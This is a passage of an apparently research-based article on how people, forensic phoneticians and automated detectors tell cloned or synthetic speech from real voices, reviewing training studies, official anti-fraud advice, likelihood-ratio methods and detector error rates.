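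d' measures everything a listener can use. An individual sign tends to survive until developers change a design, then disappear quickly rather than fade gradually. In the invented example of missing breaths, the likelihood ratio fell from 8 to 1.2 with one new generation of systems. On a logarithmic scale, where a worthless sign scores 0, that is more than three halvings at once. A half-life also can't describe signs that reverse or new flaws that appear.

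The synthetic speech people hear depends on which generators are in use as well as which have been invented. If an old generator runs cheaply on a call centre's computers, people may keep hearing its flaws for years after better generators appear. The same sign could then help detect one kind of caller but not another in the same month.

To measure the pace of change properly, researchers would need to repeat a test every year. They would play the same old human and synthetic clips to new listeners each time, so any change in the answers to those clips would have to come from the listeners. They would also play new clips from generator versions with recorded dates, paired with human recordings of the same words and similar quality, to measure how much the generators had changed. Half the clips should be synthetic, every listener should get the same amount of practice, and listeners should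 rate their confidence so that researchers can check the assumptions behind d'.

Even that would only track detection as a whole. To learn when one sign became less reliable, researchers would also have to calculate its likelihood ratio each year for each family of generators, both over telephone lines and in clean recordings. Four or five yearly rounds might be enough to distinguish a slow decline from a sudden drop. The easiest first step would be to put the 13 generators and the human recordings from 2021 back into the existing game.

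## Whether training and public advice help

Players of the listening game improved modestly when the website told them the right answers, so people can learn something about how synthetic speech sounds. Mai and colleagues played labelled examples to some listeners beforehand, and this also helped modestly. To be useful outside the laboratory, such training would have to reach people before developers remove the signs, and work on generators it did not cover.

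### Twelve minutes of labelled clones

*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a short lesson on 30 native Mandarin speakers aged 20 to 32. Three people recorded sentences and a story, and the researchers cloned each voice in two ways with GPT-SoVITS, an open-source program. The basic clones relied on a short sample. For the fine-tuned clones, the researchers trained the program further on each speaker's reading of *Little Red Riding Hood*, which brought the clones closer to the original voices.

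Participants first judged 297 sentences, spoken in equal numbers by people, basic clones and fine-tuned clones. They then listened to about 12 minutes of stories, each labelled "human" or "AI", and judged another 297 recordings of new sentences. Nobody told them which features to listen for.

| Task | d' before | d' after |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people from all clones | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Telling people from basic clones | 0.51 | 0.76 |
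| Telling people from fine-tuned clones | 0.27 | 0.34 |

For a listener with no bias toward either answer, the overall change amounts to a rise in accuracy from about 58% to 61%. None of the three increases was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper's full title says that training "does not improve" discrimination, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The published statistics imply that the overall gain in d' plausibly lies between about zero and 0.3, and a gain of 0.3 would raise accuracy to about 64%.

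Any improvement came mainly from the basic clones, while the better clones remained almost as hard to detect as before. Yang and colleagues report that participants became more inclined to answer "AI", possibly just because they had noticed that two thirds of the labelled stories were synthetic. Because no comparison group took both tests without the labelled stories, practice with the same three voices could explain some or all of the improvement.

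### What the brain responses show

The researchers also recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps, and estimated how closely it followed the rise and fall of loudness in the speech. The calculation was:

w = (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹Sᵀr

S holds the loudness of the speech at a range of delays, r is the recorded brain activity, and w is the strength of the brain's response at each delay. The term λI keeps the weights small so that the model doesn't fit random noise.

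Before training, brain responses to the three kinds of speech did not differ reliably. After training, they differed at delays of about 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. Each delay is the time between a change in loudness and the brain's response to it, so the result does not mean that anyone's brain recognised a clone within 55 milliseconds.

Yang and colleagues suggest that people have the neural capacity to tell clones from human speech and need training to use it. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They report a separate test for each session, and finding a reliable difference only in the second does not establish that the difference grew. The tests also compared all three kinds of speech at once, so part of the result could reflect a difference between the two kinds of clone.

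The responses are averages over many sentences, but a person on the phone has to judge one caller. When the researchers trained software to classify the speech from the pattern of activity across 61 electrodes at each moment, it did no better than guessing.

An analysis of the recordings suggests that the audible differences between human and cloned speech may be small. Human speech had slightly stronger loudness fluctuations at rates of about 5 to 12 per second, which correspond roughly to syllables and speech sounds. If the differences between matched sentences follow a bell curve, the human version had the stronger fluctuations in about 70% of pairs with a basic clone and only 58% of pairs with a fine-tuned one. A listener who heard this feature perfectly but relied on it alone would still make many mistakes, although other features may be more informative.

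### Teaching students five signs

*Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that taught students explicit signs of synthetic speech. Two experts in language variation listened to 344 clips and chose five signs: odd pitch, odd pauses, audible breaths, poor sound quality, and missing or exaggerated bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t". In autumn 2023, students in six classes at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, learned these signs in a session of 15 to 20 minutes that included practice clips. Students in three other classes read an article about audio deepfakes.

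Everyone judged 20 clips a month before the lesson or reading and took the same test a month after it. The 99 trained students improved by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The 32 who had only read the article improved by four points, a statistically reliable gain that came mostly from judging human clips more accurately.

That doesn't show that reading works better than training, because the researchers tested each group's change separately, not the difference between them. There were also only four human clips, so the readers' ten-point gain on those amounts to less than half a clip per student.

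Training made students less likely to answer "unsure", but they mostly answered "fake" instead. Among clips that had left them unsure before the lesson, they later identified 85% of the synthetic ones and only about 20% of the human ones. If they called all the remaining human clips fake, their d' on these clips was about 0.2. Since 16 of the 20 clips were fake, students could score well by answering "fake" when in doubt, even if they heard no difference.

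Sun and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that short training improved classification of clips that students had been unsure about. The trained students who had been unsure about at least one clip improved by two points, but this was not statistically reliable. The equivalent students in the reading group improved by five. *Toward Transdisciplinary Approaches to Audio Deepfake Discernment* (2024) reports that pilot training made students more certain when spotting deepfakes. Certainty without better accuracy could be harmful, especially if it leads someone to trust a clone.

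The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its clips are old. Bhalli and colleagues drew on the FoR collection from 2019 and cite WaveNet from 2016, MelGAN, a neural vocoder from 2019, and Assem-VC, a voice conversion system from 2022. They also cite LJ Speech, which contains human recordings, and ASVspoof 2017, which was built around replayed recordings rather than synthetic speech. The experts had chosen their signs from collections of this kind, so the lesson should have worked well on these clips. Since students gained so little from signs fitted to those generators, there is little reason to expect the same lesson to work on newer ones.

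Teaching is also slow to catch up with new systems. The newest of these systems dates from 2022, the lesson took place in 2023 and the results appeared in late 2024. Developers took about two years to fix skipped words in early neural speech, so they could remove a comparable flaw before researchers know whether people can learn to hear it.

### From one generator to the next

People can adapt well to a synthetic voice that stays the same. *Speech perception as an active cognitive process* describes an experiment by Schwab and others in which listeners spent eight days learning to understand a speech synthesiser. They recognised about 20% of words before training and 70% afterwards, even though no word appeared twice, and they kept most of the gain for six months. Understanding a poor synthesiser differs from detecting a good one, but the experiment shows that listeners can learn how one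 system generally sounds rather than memorising particular recordings.

Learning one program's habits, such as clipping the ends of words, may not help a listener with another program. Yang and colleagues used the same generator and the same three speakers in the lesson and the tests, so they measured learning under the easiest conditions and did not test whether it transfers. In the listening game, feedback helped players less in the round with many more generators, which weakly suggests that transfer is limited.

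Research on synthetic faces addresses the question more directly. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) compared general lessons about visual flaws with lessons about the flaws of a particular image generator. Both improved detection, but the specific lessons worked better. Such lessons could help a moderator who knows which generator is producing the fakes, but someone answering the phone cannot know which lesson applies.

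Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) think lessons about specific visual flaws are largely ineffective, and in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* they trained people to use their overall impression of a face instead. According to ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), fraudsters can discard images with obvious flaws. They can also discard prerecorded voice messages with obvious flaws. It is unclear whether training overall impressions would help with voices, especially as skill with faces hardly predicts skill with voices.

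### What officials told people to listen for

Public advice has to work for every generator that fraudsters might use. The table compares examples of this advice with listening tests from about the same time.

| Date | Source | Audible sign | Evidence from the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | FTC, the US consumer protection agency | None: "Don't trust the voice" | Listeners caught 73% of clips from VITS, a 2021 generator |
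| October 2024 | NCSC, Switzerland's cyber security centre | "metallic and monotonous" | Listeners caught 61% of ElevenLabs clones |
| December 2024 | FBI | "tone and word choice" | As above |
| June 2025 | Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre | Flat tone, unexpected noises, "choppy sentences" | Listeners rated ElevenLabs clones about as natural as people |
| September 2025 | ABA Foundation, a US banking charity, with the FBI | "flat or unnatural" tone | Listeners could barely tell ElevenLabs clones from people |
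| July 2026 | FBI | "tone and word choice" | Players caught 61% of clips from commercial services |
| August 2026 | NCSC, Switzerland | None | As above |

In 2023, when listeners could still catch many synthetic clips, the FTC was already telling people not to trust the voice and to call back on a number they knew. Its advice named no audible sign, so better generators have not made it obsolete. An undated FTC page, *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, repeats the warning about the voice.

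The Swiss centre's advice offers the clearest comparison over time. NCSC's *European Cyber Security Month (ESCM)* (2024) warned older people about metallic and monotonous voices. NCSC's *Week 31* (2026) instead advises people not to rely on a voice alone and to consider whether the caller behaves like the person they know. Both pages recommend hanging up and calling back, so the main change is that the 2026 page leaves out the audible signs. This may be partly because that page is mostly about interactive video and future scams.

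The FBI's advice has changed less. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) recommended listening closely, agreeing on a family code word and calling back. In May 2025, the FBI put verification at the top of its tips for spotting a fake message and added that real and cloned voices "can sound nearly identical". It kept the advice to listen closely and repeated it in December 2025 and July 2026. If two voices sound nearly identical, listening more closely to tone is unlikely to help much. Word choice is a better clue, since a stranger with a perfect clone can still use words the real person wouldn't.

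Flat tone was an especially poor sign to choose in 2025, when Bakkouche and colleagues showed that it can make real people sound like mediocre clones. Lavan and colleagues published their near-chance results in the same month as the ABA Foundation's *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025). The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) advises listening for choppy sentences, a sign that also recalls older generators.

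Old advice can stay in circulation for years. *Deep Fakes*, a page by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), lists metallic sound, monotony, mispronunciation, accents that don't match the speaker, unnatural noises and delay as signs of synthetic speech. The page has no date, but it refers to the EU's AI law as a draft, so it must predate August 2024, when the law entered into force. The BSI says that knowing such flaws can "significantly increase" detection, but the Maryland experiment did not support this claim. The agency also suggests practising with Fraunhofer AISEC's application.

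In August 2026, Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone* found the BSI list still online and checked each sign. Delay once seemed a promising sign in live calls because a voice conversion system has to receive some speech before it can change it. Notebookcheck cites a company that measured a delay of about 20 milliseconds for one such system on an ordinary computer, compared with 100 to 200 milliseconds for a mobile connection. The BSI also argues that a fraudster in a live conversation can't listen to the output first and discard a bad take, and this argument still has some force.

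Some newer lists avoid going out of date by including signs broad enough to fit almost any voice. *Deepfakes and Vishing*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, warns of voices that sound "overly polished" or "slightly 'off'". Most callers could fit one description or the other, so the combined sign is probably about as common in real voices as in synthetic ones. FINRA's warning about mispronounced names is more useful, because generators still make this mistake.

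The Competition Bureau's *Watch out for AI-generated government impersonators* (2026) tells Canadians to be cautious of unexpected calls, pressure to act quickly and requests for money or personal information. These warning signs do not depend on which speech generator a scammer uses. But iPhone in Canada's *Competition Bureau Warns Scammers are Now Using AI Fakes of Politicians* (2026) also mentions voices that sound "robotic and flat", and readers may remember a sound more easily than a procedure.

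An obsolete sign can still be useful. Suppose that 5% of synthetic calls and 1% of human calls sound metallic, and that the two kinds of call are equally common. Hearing a metallic voice then raises the chance that a call is synthetic from 50% to 83%, but hearing a clear one lowers it only to 49%. People told to listen for a metallic voice may therefore be wrongly reassured by a clear one.

### The cost of doubting real callers

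Groh and colleagues found that people rarely suspect a synthetic voice unless something prompts them to, which is the best argument for awareness campaigns. Someone who doesn't know that a program can copy a grandson's voice has little reason to check. A campaign can tell people this without teaching them any audible signs.

Listeners also suspect real people of being synthetic. Notebookcheck argues that listening harder makes things "measurably worse", citing the fall in accuracy on human clips that Müller and Choong found. Müller and Choong did not test the effect of advice, so their study can't establish this. Still, listeners in the study by Bhatti and colleagues associated a flat tone with automation, and some people naturally speak that way. A genuine caller who has lost their voice may even use a speech synthesiser.

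How much a false suspicion costs depends on what the listener does next. Calling back makes sense whenever:

chance of fraud × possible loss > cost of checking

If a caller asks for €30,000 and the time and embarrassment of checking are equivalent to losing €10, checking is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 1 in 3,000, assuming the check works. But if refusing to help a relative in real trouble would do €3,000 worth of harm, refusing only makes sense when the chance of fraud is above about 9%.

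Listening to a voice does little to help someone decide whether to check who is calling. In the main test by Barrington and colleagues, listeners judged 39% of clones and 67% of real recordings to be human, so a clone was about 0.58 times as likely as a real recording to be judged human. If the chance that a caller is a clone starts at 1%, judging the voice human lowers it to about 0.6%. That is still far above 1 in 3,000, so calling back makes sense whether or not the voice sounds human.

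The calculation applies only to requests for money or sensitive information, since few people could call back everyone who rings. It also leaves out the effect on businesses. National Trading Standards' *phone scams take sinister twist as victims voices cloned* warns that cloning makes it harder for legitimate businesses and consumers to tell real interactions from fraudulent ones. A bank employee who calls with an urgent warning about a customer's account may lose time while the customer checks that the call is real.

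Even perfect detection of synthetic speech would leave people exposed to human impostors. Notebookcheck recounts a case from July 2026 in which an 80-year-old woman in Kühlungsborn, Germany, got a call about a supposed accident and a demand for €30,000 in bail. A woman on the line sounded so much like her daughter that she went to get the money. On the way she happened to meet her grandson, who called the police. Nobody knows whether the voice was synthetic or belonged to a human impostor. The Swiss centre points out that people in such a stressful situation may simply believe that they recognise a relative.

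## How forensic phoneticians examine a suspect recording

Someone who answers the phone has seconds to judge a voice and only memory to compare it with. A forensic phonetician can replay a recording of the call for hours, measure it, and compare it with other recordings of the person who seems to be speaking. However, phoneticians developed these methods to tell people apart, not to detect synthetic speech.

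### From the file to the measurements

Laboratories differ in the details. In OSAC's *Process Map of Current Practices in Forensic Speaker Recognition* (2019), a US standards committee's description of existing practice, the examiner first decides whether the case is suitable. The examiner needs to know where the recording came from, whether the file is the original, and whether it contains enough clear speech. Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Introduction to forensic voice comparison*, warn that recordings in real cases are often poor and that the two being compared were often made in different conditions. A typical pair is an intercepted phone call and a police interview.

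Looking for cuts and edits is a separate task from comparing speakers. IAFPA's *Guidance*, a list of resources from the forensic phoneticians' professional association, links to one manual for speaker comparison and another for checking audio authenticity. A file without edits may still be synthetic, because a fraudster can generate a whole message at once.

The examiner then listens closely many times and notes features such as accent, unusual consonants, a creaky or breathy voice, and hesitations. Someone also has to transcribe the speech, because comparing two people's vowels requires knowing which words the vowels come from. A case study for REF, Britain's assessment of university research, cites an argument that police officers and other non-linguists should not transcribe forensic audio, which is often very poor.

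Once the transcript is aligned with the sound, the examiner can measure individual features such as formants, which are resonances of the throat and mouth that strengthen some frequencies in a vowel. The first formant, F1, falls as the tongue rises, and the second, F2, rises as the tongue moves forward. Software can estimate both at the midpoint of the vowel, where neighbouring sounds usually affect them least. Fairclough, Brown and Kirchhübel report in *Reviewing the performance of formants for Forensic Voice Comparison* that courts in Northern Ireland insist on formant analysis, but that some phonetic research has begun to challenge the thinking behind it.

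For consonants such as "p" and "t", the examiner can measure the burst of air and the delay before the vocal folds start to vibrate. The average rate of vibration and how much it varies describe the speaker's pitch. A breathy voice has more noise relative to its regular vibration than a clear one, so the balance of noise and vibration is one measure of voice quality. The examiner can also time the pauses and note where in the sentence they fall.

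### Stating the strength of the evidence

The examiner takes the same measurements from recordings of the known speaker and works out a likelihood ratio. It has the same form as the ratio for a folk cue but compares a different pair of explanations:

likelihood ratio = P(findings | same speaker) / P(findings | different speakers)

The ratio depends on how often recordings of different speakers would match, as well as on how similar the two recordings are. In an invented example, both recordings contain an unusual "s", and 80% of pairs of recordings by one such speaker would match this closely. If 40% of pairs from different speakers would also match this closely, the ratio is only 2, but if 2% would, it is 40. The examiner therefore needs data on how common the feature is among people who might have made the call, such as men from the same region.

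Some examiners report the likelihood ratio as a number and others use a verbal scale. As with a folk cue, a ratio of 40 means that the odds set by the other evidence are multiplied by 40, not that the odds are 40 to 1 that the suspect spoke.

### Why a voice is not a fingerprint

The word "voiceprint" suggests that a voice identifies its owner as a fingerprint does. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the spectrogram, a picture of the energy in speech at each frequency over time. Wartime researchers at Bell Laboratories hoped to identify enemy radio speakers from spectrograms, but warned that one person's speech could look different on different occasions. Lawrence Kersta was much less cautious in 1962, when he compared spectrograms of the same ten words by eye and reported 99.65% correct identifications.

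A larger test at Michigan State University produced less impressive results in 1972. Its 29 trained examiners made 34,996 comparisons. In conditions meant to resemble casework, the false match rate was about 6% and the false exclusion rate about 13%. The researchers estimated that these rates would fall to about 2% and 5% if examiners could decline to answer, but that only 74% of comparisons would then produce a decision.

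Voices vary with mood, tiredness, illness, audience and age, and different people's voices overlap. Even Queen Elizabeth II's vowels changed between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those of the early 1970s. The US National Research Council urged great caution about voiceprints in 1979, and examiners gradually moved to broader methods, but *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites a forensic laboratory service in Maharashtra, India, that still describes the voice as "akin to a fingerprint".

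Even if every voice were unique, recognising a voice would not prove that its owner had spoken, because software could have cloned it.

### When the same-speaker question misses a clone

The usual likelihood ratio compares the suspect with other people and leaves out the possibility of a clone. Suppose investigators think there is a 45% chance that the suspect made a call, a 45% chance that somebody else did, and a 10% chance that the voice is a clone of the suspect. An examiner then reports a ratio of 100 in favour of the same speaker. If a good clone would produce the same findings as often as the suspect would, the chances become 81% for the suspect, 1% for somebody else and 18% for a clone.

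In this invented case, the comparison nearly rules out another human speaker, as it is meant to. But the suspect is still 4.5 times as likely as the clone, and the chance of a clone has risen because another human speaker is now very unlikely.

Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, tested whether this can happen in practice. They recruited two of the three examiners who routinely compared speakers for criminal cases in the Czech Republic. One of them analysed 20 four-sentence recordings of four Czech public figures. Each speaker had one human recording, two entirely synthetic ones and two in which a synthetic sentence replaced a human one. The clones came from YourTTS, an open system from 2022, and from the ElevenLabs service as it was in 2024.

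The examiner listened to each recording, measured its pitch and ran software that compared it with a separate recording of the real person. The table gives the software's same-speaker ratios and how often the examiner concluded that a recording might be synthetic.

| Recordings | Same-speaker likelihood ratios | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.1 to 388 | 0 of 4 |
| YourTTS, all four sentences | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | 4 of 4 |
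| ElevenLabs, all four sentences | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | 2 of 4 |
| YourTTS, one sentence | 215 for one of them | 4 of 4 |
| ElevenLabs, one sentence | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 of 4 |

The YourTTS clones failed the same-speaker comparison, so an examiner relying on that test alone would not have attributed them to the person they imitated. Three of the four full ElevenLabs clones passed it, and the examiner did not flag the two with the highest ratios. One of those two had an average pitch of about 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the known recording. But a person's pitch changes with mood and setting, so a difference like this doesn't establish that a voice is synthetic.

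Recordings with a single synthetic sentence are difficult because the software calculated one ratio for the whole recording, so three human sentences could outweigh the synthetic one. Close listening sometimes made up for this. The examiner flagged a YourTTS recording despite its ratio of 215, after hearing an artifact between 13 and 17 seconds.

The experiment had only four speakers and one examiner, so it shows that such mistakes can happen but can't establish how often. Examiners might miss more clones in routine casework, because this examiner knew that some recordings were synthetic and had been told to consider that possibility. Malinka and colleagues also counted hedged conclusions such as "synthesis or channel effect" as flags. The examiner wrongly flagged none of the four human recordings, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because an examiner who wrongly flagged 40% of human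 recordings would still get all four right 13% of the time.

Malinka and colleagues recommend that laboratories report the identity of the speaker and the origin of the recording as separate conclusions. If a laboratory has no method that it has tested under conditions like those of the case, it should call the origin inconclusive.

### Tests of trained listeners

Three tests, from 2021, 2022 and 2026, included people with phonetic or linguistic training. The newest clones in these tests date from 2024, so none of them covers current generators.

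In *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*, Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021) analysed answers from 165 people, some of them linguists, who each rated 32 clips. The synthetic clips came from three systems in the 2019 database behind the first round of the listening game. Overall accuracy was 56%. The linguists did slightly better than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. The linguists only listened to the clips, and Terblanche and colleagues called for a test of the full procedure, which also includes measurements.

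In *Spoofed speech from the perspective of a forensic phonetician* (Kirchhübel and Brown, 2022), one experienced phonetician assessed 300 samples by ear and by measurement. Spoofing methods that had caused trouble for automatic systems in earlier work did not trouble the phonetician, although one type of synthesis produced speech with many natural characteristics. This is good evidence that experts and software make different mistakes, but it is limited evidence about experts in general or about voices made since 2022.

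In the 2026 study, both Czech examiners also judged single sentences by ear, without tools or known recordings. They caught 94% of the English sentences and 84% of the Czech sentences in fully synthetic YourTTS recordings, but only 65% and 63% of those from ElevenLabs. Detection fell similarly in both languages, so the examiners' weaker knowledge of English can't be the main explanation.

These averages combine very different results from two examiners. On the Czech recordings, Examiner A accepted all 16 human sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 synthetic sentences in the full ElevenLabs clones. Examiner B caught all 16 synthetic sentences but also called 11 of the 16 human ones synthetic. After the usual correction for perfect scores, d' is about 1.3 for A and 1.4 for B, so they were about equally sensitive but leaned in opposite directions, much like the invented listeners Ben and Anna.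 Both values are higher than the 0.7 for Barrington and colleagues' untrained listeners on ElevenLabs clones, but they are rough and come from different clips.

Malinka and colleagues also had results from 82 untrained listeners for the same English recordings. They compared the groups using F1, a score that combines the share of synthetic sentences a listener catches with the share of flagged sentences that are synthetic. For full ElevenLabs clones, the examiners scored 0.79 and the untrained listeners 0.48. If both groups' scores were calculated the same way, the examiners caught 65% of the cloned sentences and the untrained listeners about 32%.

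The gap probably overstates the examiners' advantage, because a fully synthetic recording contains no human sentences to flag by mistake. Someone who always answered "synthetic" would get a perfect score. False alarms do count in recordings with one synthetic sentence, where the examiners scored 0.68 on YourTTS, well below the untrained listeners' 0.90. On ElevenLabs, the examiners were slightly ahead, at 0.35 to 0.29.

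The examiners in the Czech test seemed to know when they were guessing. They gave 44 of their 46 wrong answers with low certainty and none with high certainty. This is useful if they were more certain when they were right. By contrast, Ivory and colleagues found that ordinary listeners' confidence hardly predicted whether they were right about a voice.

### What expert practice adds

The listening tests leave out most of what distinguishes expert practice. The Czech examiners spent two to three hours on 65 recordings, or two to three minutes each. In a real case, an examiner can spend much longer. The examiner also has recordings of the known speaker, while a relative has only a memory of the voice, and can check, for example, whether that speaker normally pronounces "s" this way.

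Experts also document their findings, such as which vowel differed and by how much, so that another examiner can repeat the measurement and a defence lawyer can challenge it. This kind of checking isn't possible when an examiner reports only that a voice sounded robotic.

Error rates are the weakest point in examining a recording for synthetic speech. A laboratory can measure how often its speaker comparisons are wrong by testing its methods on recordings of known speakers, but no comparable record exists for synthetic speech. In *Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection*, a project of London's Metropolitan Police and the University of York, Bartle, Boyle and colleagues (2026) state that experts have no established and validated framework for questions about deepfakes.

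One planned method combines phonetic analysis, signal processing and automated detectors. Its developers intend to test it on recordings they did not use to develop it. In *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes describe related work with 16 speakers of four varieties of English. They use ElevenLabs for both text-to-speech and voice conversion to check whether the same features reveal both kinds of synthetic speech.

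### Comparing clones vowel by vowel

Published error rates exist for some individual features. In *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied segmental features, which are properties of individual vowels and consonants. They collected recordings of six Americans (four from YouTube interviews, two from public speech collections) and used ElevenLabs and Parrot AI to generate more than 1,500 sentences in the same voices. Software aligned the speech with a transcript, and the researchers checked the alignment by hand.

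For each speaker, they built one statistical model of the real formants and another of the cloned ones. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for a new vowel indicates which kind of speech it resembles more. To score the ratios, they used a measure called Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over synthetic vowels + average of log₂(1 + LR) over human vowels]

Here LR is the likelihood ratio for synthetic over human speech. Cllr is 1 if every ratio is 1, and 0 if the evidence is perfect. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A synthetic vowel with a ratio of 8 contributes a term of 0.17 to the average for synthetic vowels, while one with a ratio of 1/8 contributes 3.17.

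| Feature | Equal error rate, real against cloned | Cllr |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint formants of the vowel in "book" | 4.4% to 15.1% | 0.21 to 0.44 |
| Midpoint formants of each speaker's next best vowel | 10.5% to 27.8% | 0.40 to 0.76 |
| Formants across all vowels | 21.1% to 37.6% | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| Pitch across the recording | 31.4% to 42.1% | 0.86 to 0.97 |

The ranges cover the six speakers. Single vowels worked much better than averages over a whole recording, which fits how generators learn, since a clone can match a speaker's overall range of resonances and still place one vowel slightly wrong. Sun and colleagues add that generators seldom explicitly model creaky voice or the lengthening of final syllables, although both can mark a speaker's identity and style.

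The vowel in "book" is weaker evidence of cloning than its error rates suggest. When Yang and colleagues compared real recordings of each speaker from different sessions, the same vowel also separated those best, with error rates of 17% to 28%. Some of its power may therefore come from how much the vowel varies between recordings rather than from faults in the clones. But for all six speakers, it separated clones from real speech better than it separated two real sessions, so cloning errors probably contribute too.

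The method also depends on clones of the right person's voice made with the right program. An examiner who suspected a different program would have to make new clones and rebuild the model, and might never learn which program the fraudster used.

Other researchers start from features that experts choose by ear. Khanjani and others gave automated detectors labels based on the five signs later taught to students in Maryland. Bhalli and colleagues report that the labels significantly improved the detectors' accuracy, and *ALDAS* (2024) proposes having software assign them. The improvement suggests that the experts heard something those detectors had missed, but it doesn't give an error rate for a human examiner using the five signs.

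### Telephone lines and new generators

A traditional telephone channel carries roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the hiss of an "s" and the sharper part of a "t" burst. The vibration of a deep voice, at around 100 hertz, also falls outside this range, although software can recover the pitch from the spacing of the higher frequencies. The first formant usually survives, but a poor line can distort it in vowels such as the one in "book", where it is close to the lower limit. *Voice quality in telephone speech* notes that little is known about how telephone channels affect measurements of breathy and creaky voices.

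In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) measured how telephone and internet compression affects 36 acoustic features. They trained software on clean clips from 2019 and tested it on 181,566 clips from seven channel conditions, one of them uncompressed. With all 36 features, the equal error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. With only four measures of the first formant, it rose from 17.0% to 22.9%.

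The test clips also came from different generators, so compression did not cause the whole increase. The spread between channels, which is better evidence, was 13.1 points for the full set and 3.4 points for the formant measures. The formant measures were steadier but hardly more accurate in the end, and both sets were wrong nearly a quarter of the time. Sukhdeve and colleagues caution that the steadiness may reflect how their formant-tracking software behaves on damaged audio.

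Compression and background noise also affect listeners' judgments. In the 2021 test by Terblanche and colleagues, listeners mistook speech from the two weaker generators for human speech about 20% of the time in clean audio and about 45% of the time in restaurant noise. A simulated mobile line had a similar effect. On a bad internet call, listeners became suspicious of real and synthetic speech alike, and the typical listener judged fewer than half of the real recordings to be human.

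Nobody has followed the same measurements across several generations of software, so it isn't known whether features measured by instruments stay useful longer than those heard by ear. Average pitch is easy to measure but was nearly useless for detecting the clones in the 2025 study. The first formant worked better on some 2019 generators than on others. It averaged 666 hertz in human speech and 553 in synthetic speech overall, but 660 in speech from one voice conversion system that filtered its input.

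Small differences in single vowels may last longer than a robotic tone, because listeners can't hear them and don't complain, so developers have less reason to fix them. They could still vanish by accident when a company trains its next model on more recordings. Better processing of real calls could also make them less useful for telling real speech from synthetic. The programme of IAFPA (2026), the association's annual conference, includes a talk on harmless AI processing, which might leave machine-made traces in a real person's voice.

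Unlike a listener relying on a folk cue, an examiner can retest a feature when a new generator appears. The examiner can clone the known speaker with it, send the clones through a similar phone line and measure the feature's likelihood ratio again. If the ratio has moved close to 1, the examiner can stop using the feature before it misleads a court.

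## Whether automated detectors age in the same way

An automated detector is a program trained on labelled recordings to separate human from synthetic speech. It can pick up traces that nobody can hear, and its developers can test it on thousands of clips when a new generator appears. But it learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, so it can also go out of date.

### From recording to score

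*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes current detectors as having two parts, one that extracts features from the sound and one that classifies them. In their listening game, Müller and Choong used a common pairing, the speech model wav2vec 2.0 followed by the classifier AASIST.

Wav2vec 2.0 learned from a large stock of unlabelled recordings and was not designed to detect anything. The training procedure hid short stretches of sound, and the model had to pick the right content for each gap from several candidates. To do this well, it had to learn which sounds normally follow which in speech. For every 20 milliseconds of a new recording, it produces a list of numbers, 1,024 in the larger versions, and nobody decided what each number should represent.

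AASIST looks for patterns in these feature lists. It links moments in time to one another, and positions in the lists to one another, then calculates a weight for each link. An oddity in one part of a word can then count for more if a related one occurs later. AASIST outputs a single score for the whole recording.

Developers train the detector on correctly labelled human and synthetic clips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that human clips score higher and synthetic ones lower. Developers train many research detectors on ASVspoof 2019, the database behind the first round of the listening game. During training, they can also adjust wav2vec 2.0 itself, but King warns that this may improve accuracy on familiar generators and reduce it on unfamiliar ones.

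### From score to verdict

The score is not a probability. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the detector calls every clip that scores below it synthetic. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector scores 100 human and 100 synthetic clips:

| Threshold | Human clips wrongly flagged | Synthetic clips missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 1, both error rates are 10%, so the equal error rate is 10%. A listener with a d' of 0.92, the value for the game's players in 2026, would have an equal error rate of about 32%.

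Researchers find this threshold after they know which clips are synthetic, whereas a bank or phone company has to set it in advance. The right setting can change a lot. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which swapping one set of test clips for another moved the point where the two error rates met from -3.78 to 1.95. Anyone who kept the first setting would have missed more synthetic clips than the equal error rate implied.

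### The detector in the listening game

In 2026, Müller and Choong's detector classified 94.5% of the clips correctly, far more than the human players did. It scored over 99% on four of the ten families of generators, but only 83.7% on codec language models and 84.7% on diffusion systems. The paper's abstract says that accuracy stayed above 94.5% "across all conditions", which these two figures contradict.

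None of these scores reliably measures how the detector performs on unseen generators. The detector was trained on a mix of public and internal data that the paper does not itemise, and the game's clips came from public collections, so the training data may have included some of the same generators, or even the same recordings. A low score for one family might only mean that the training data contained few examples of it.

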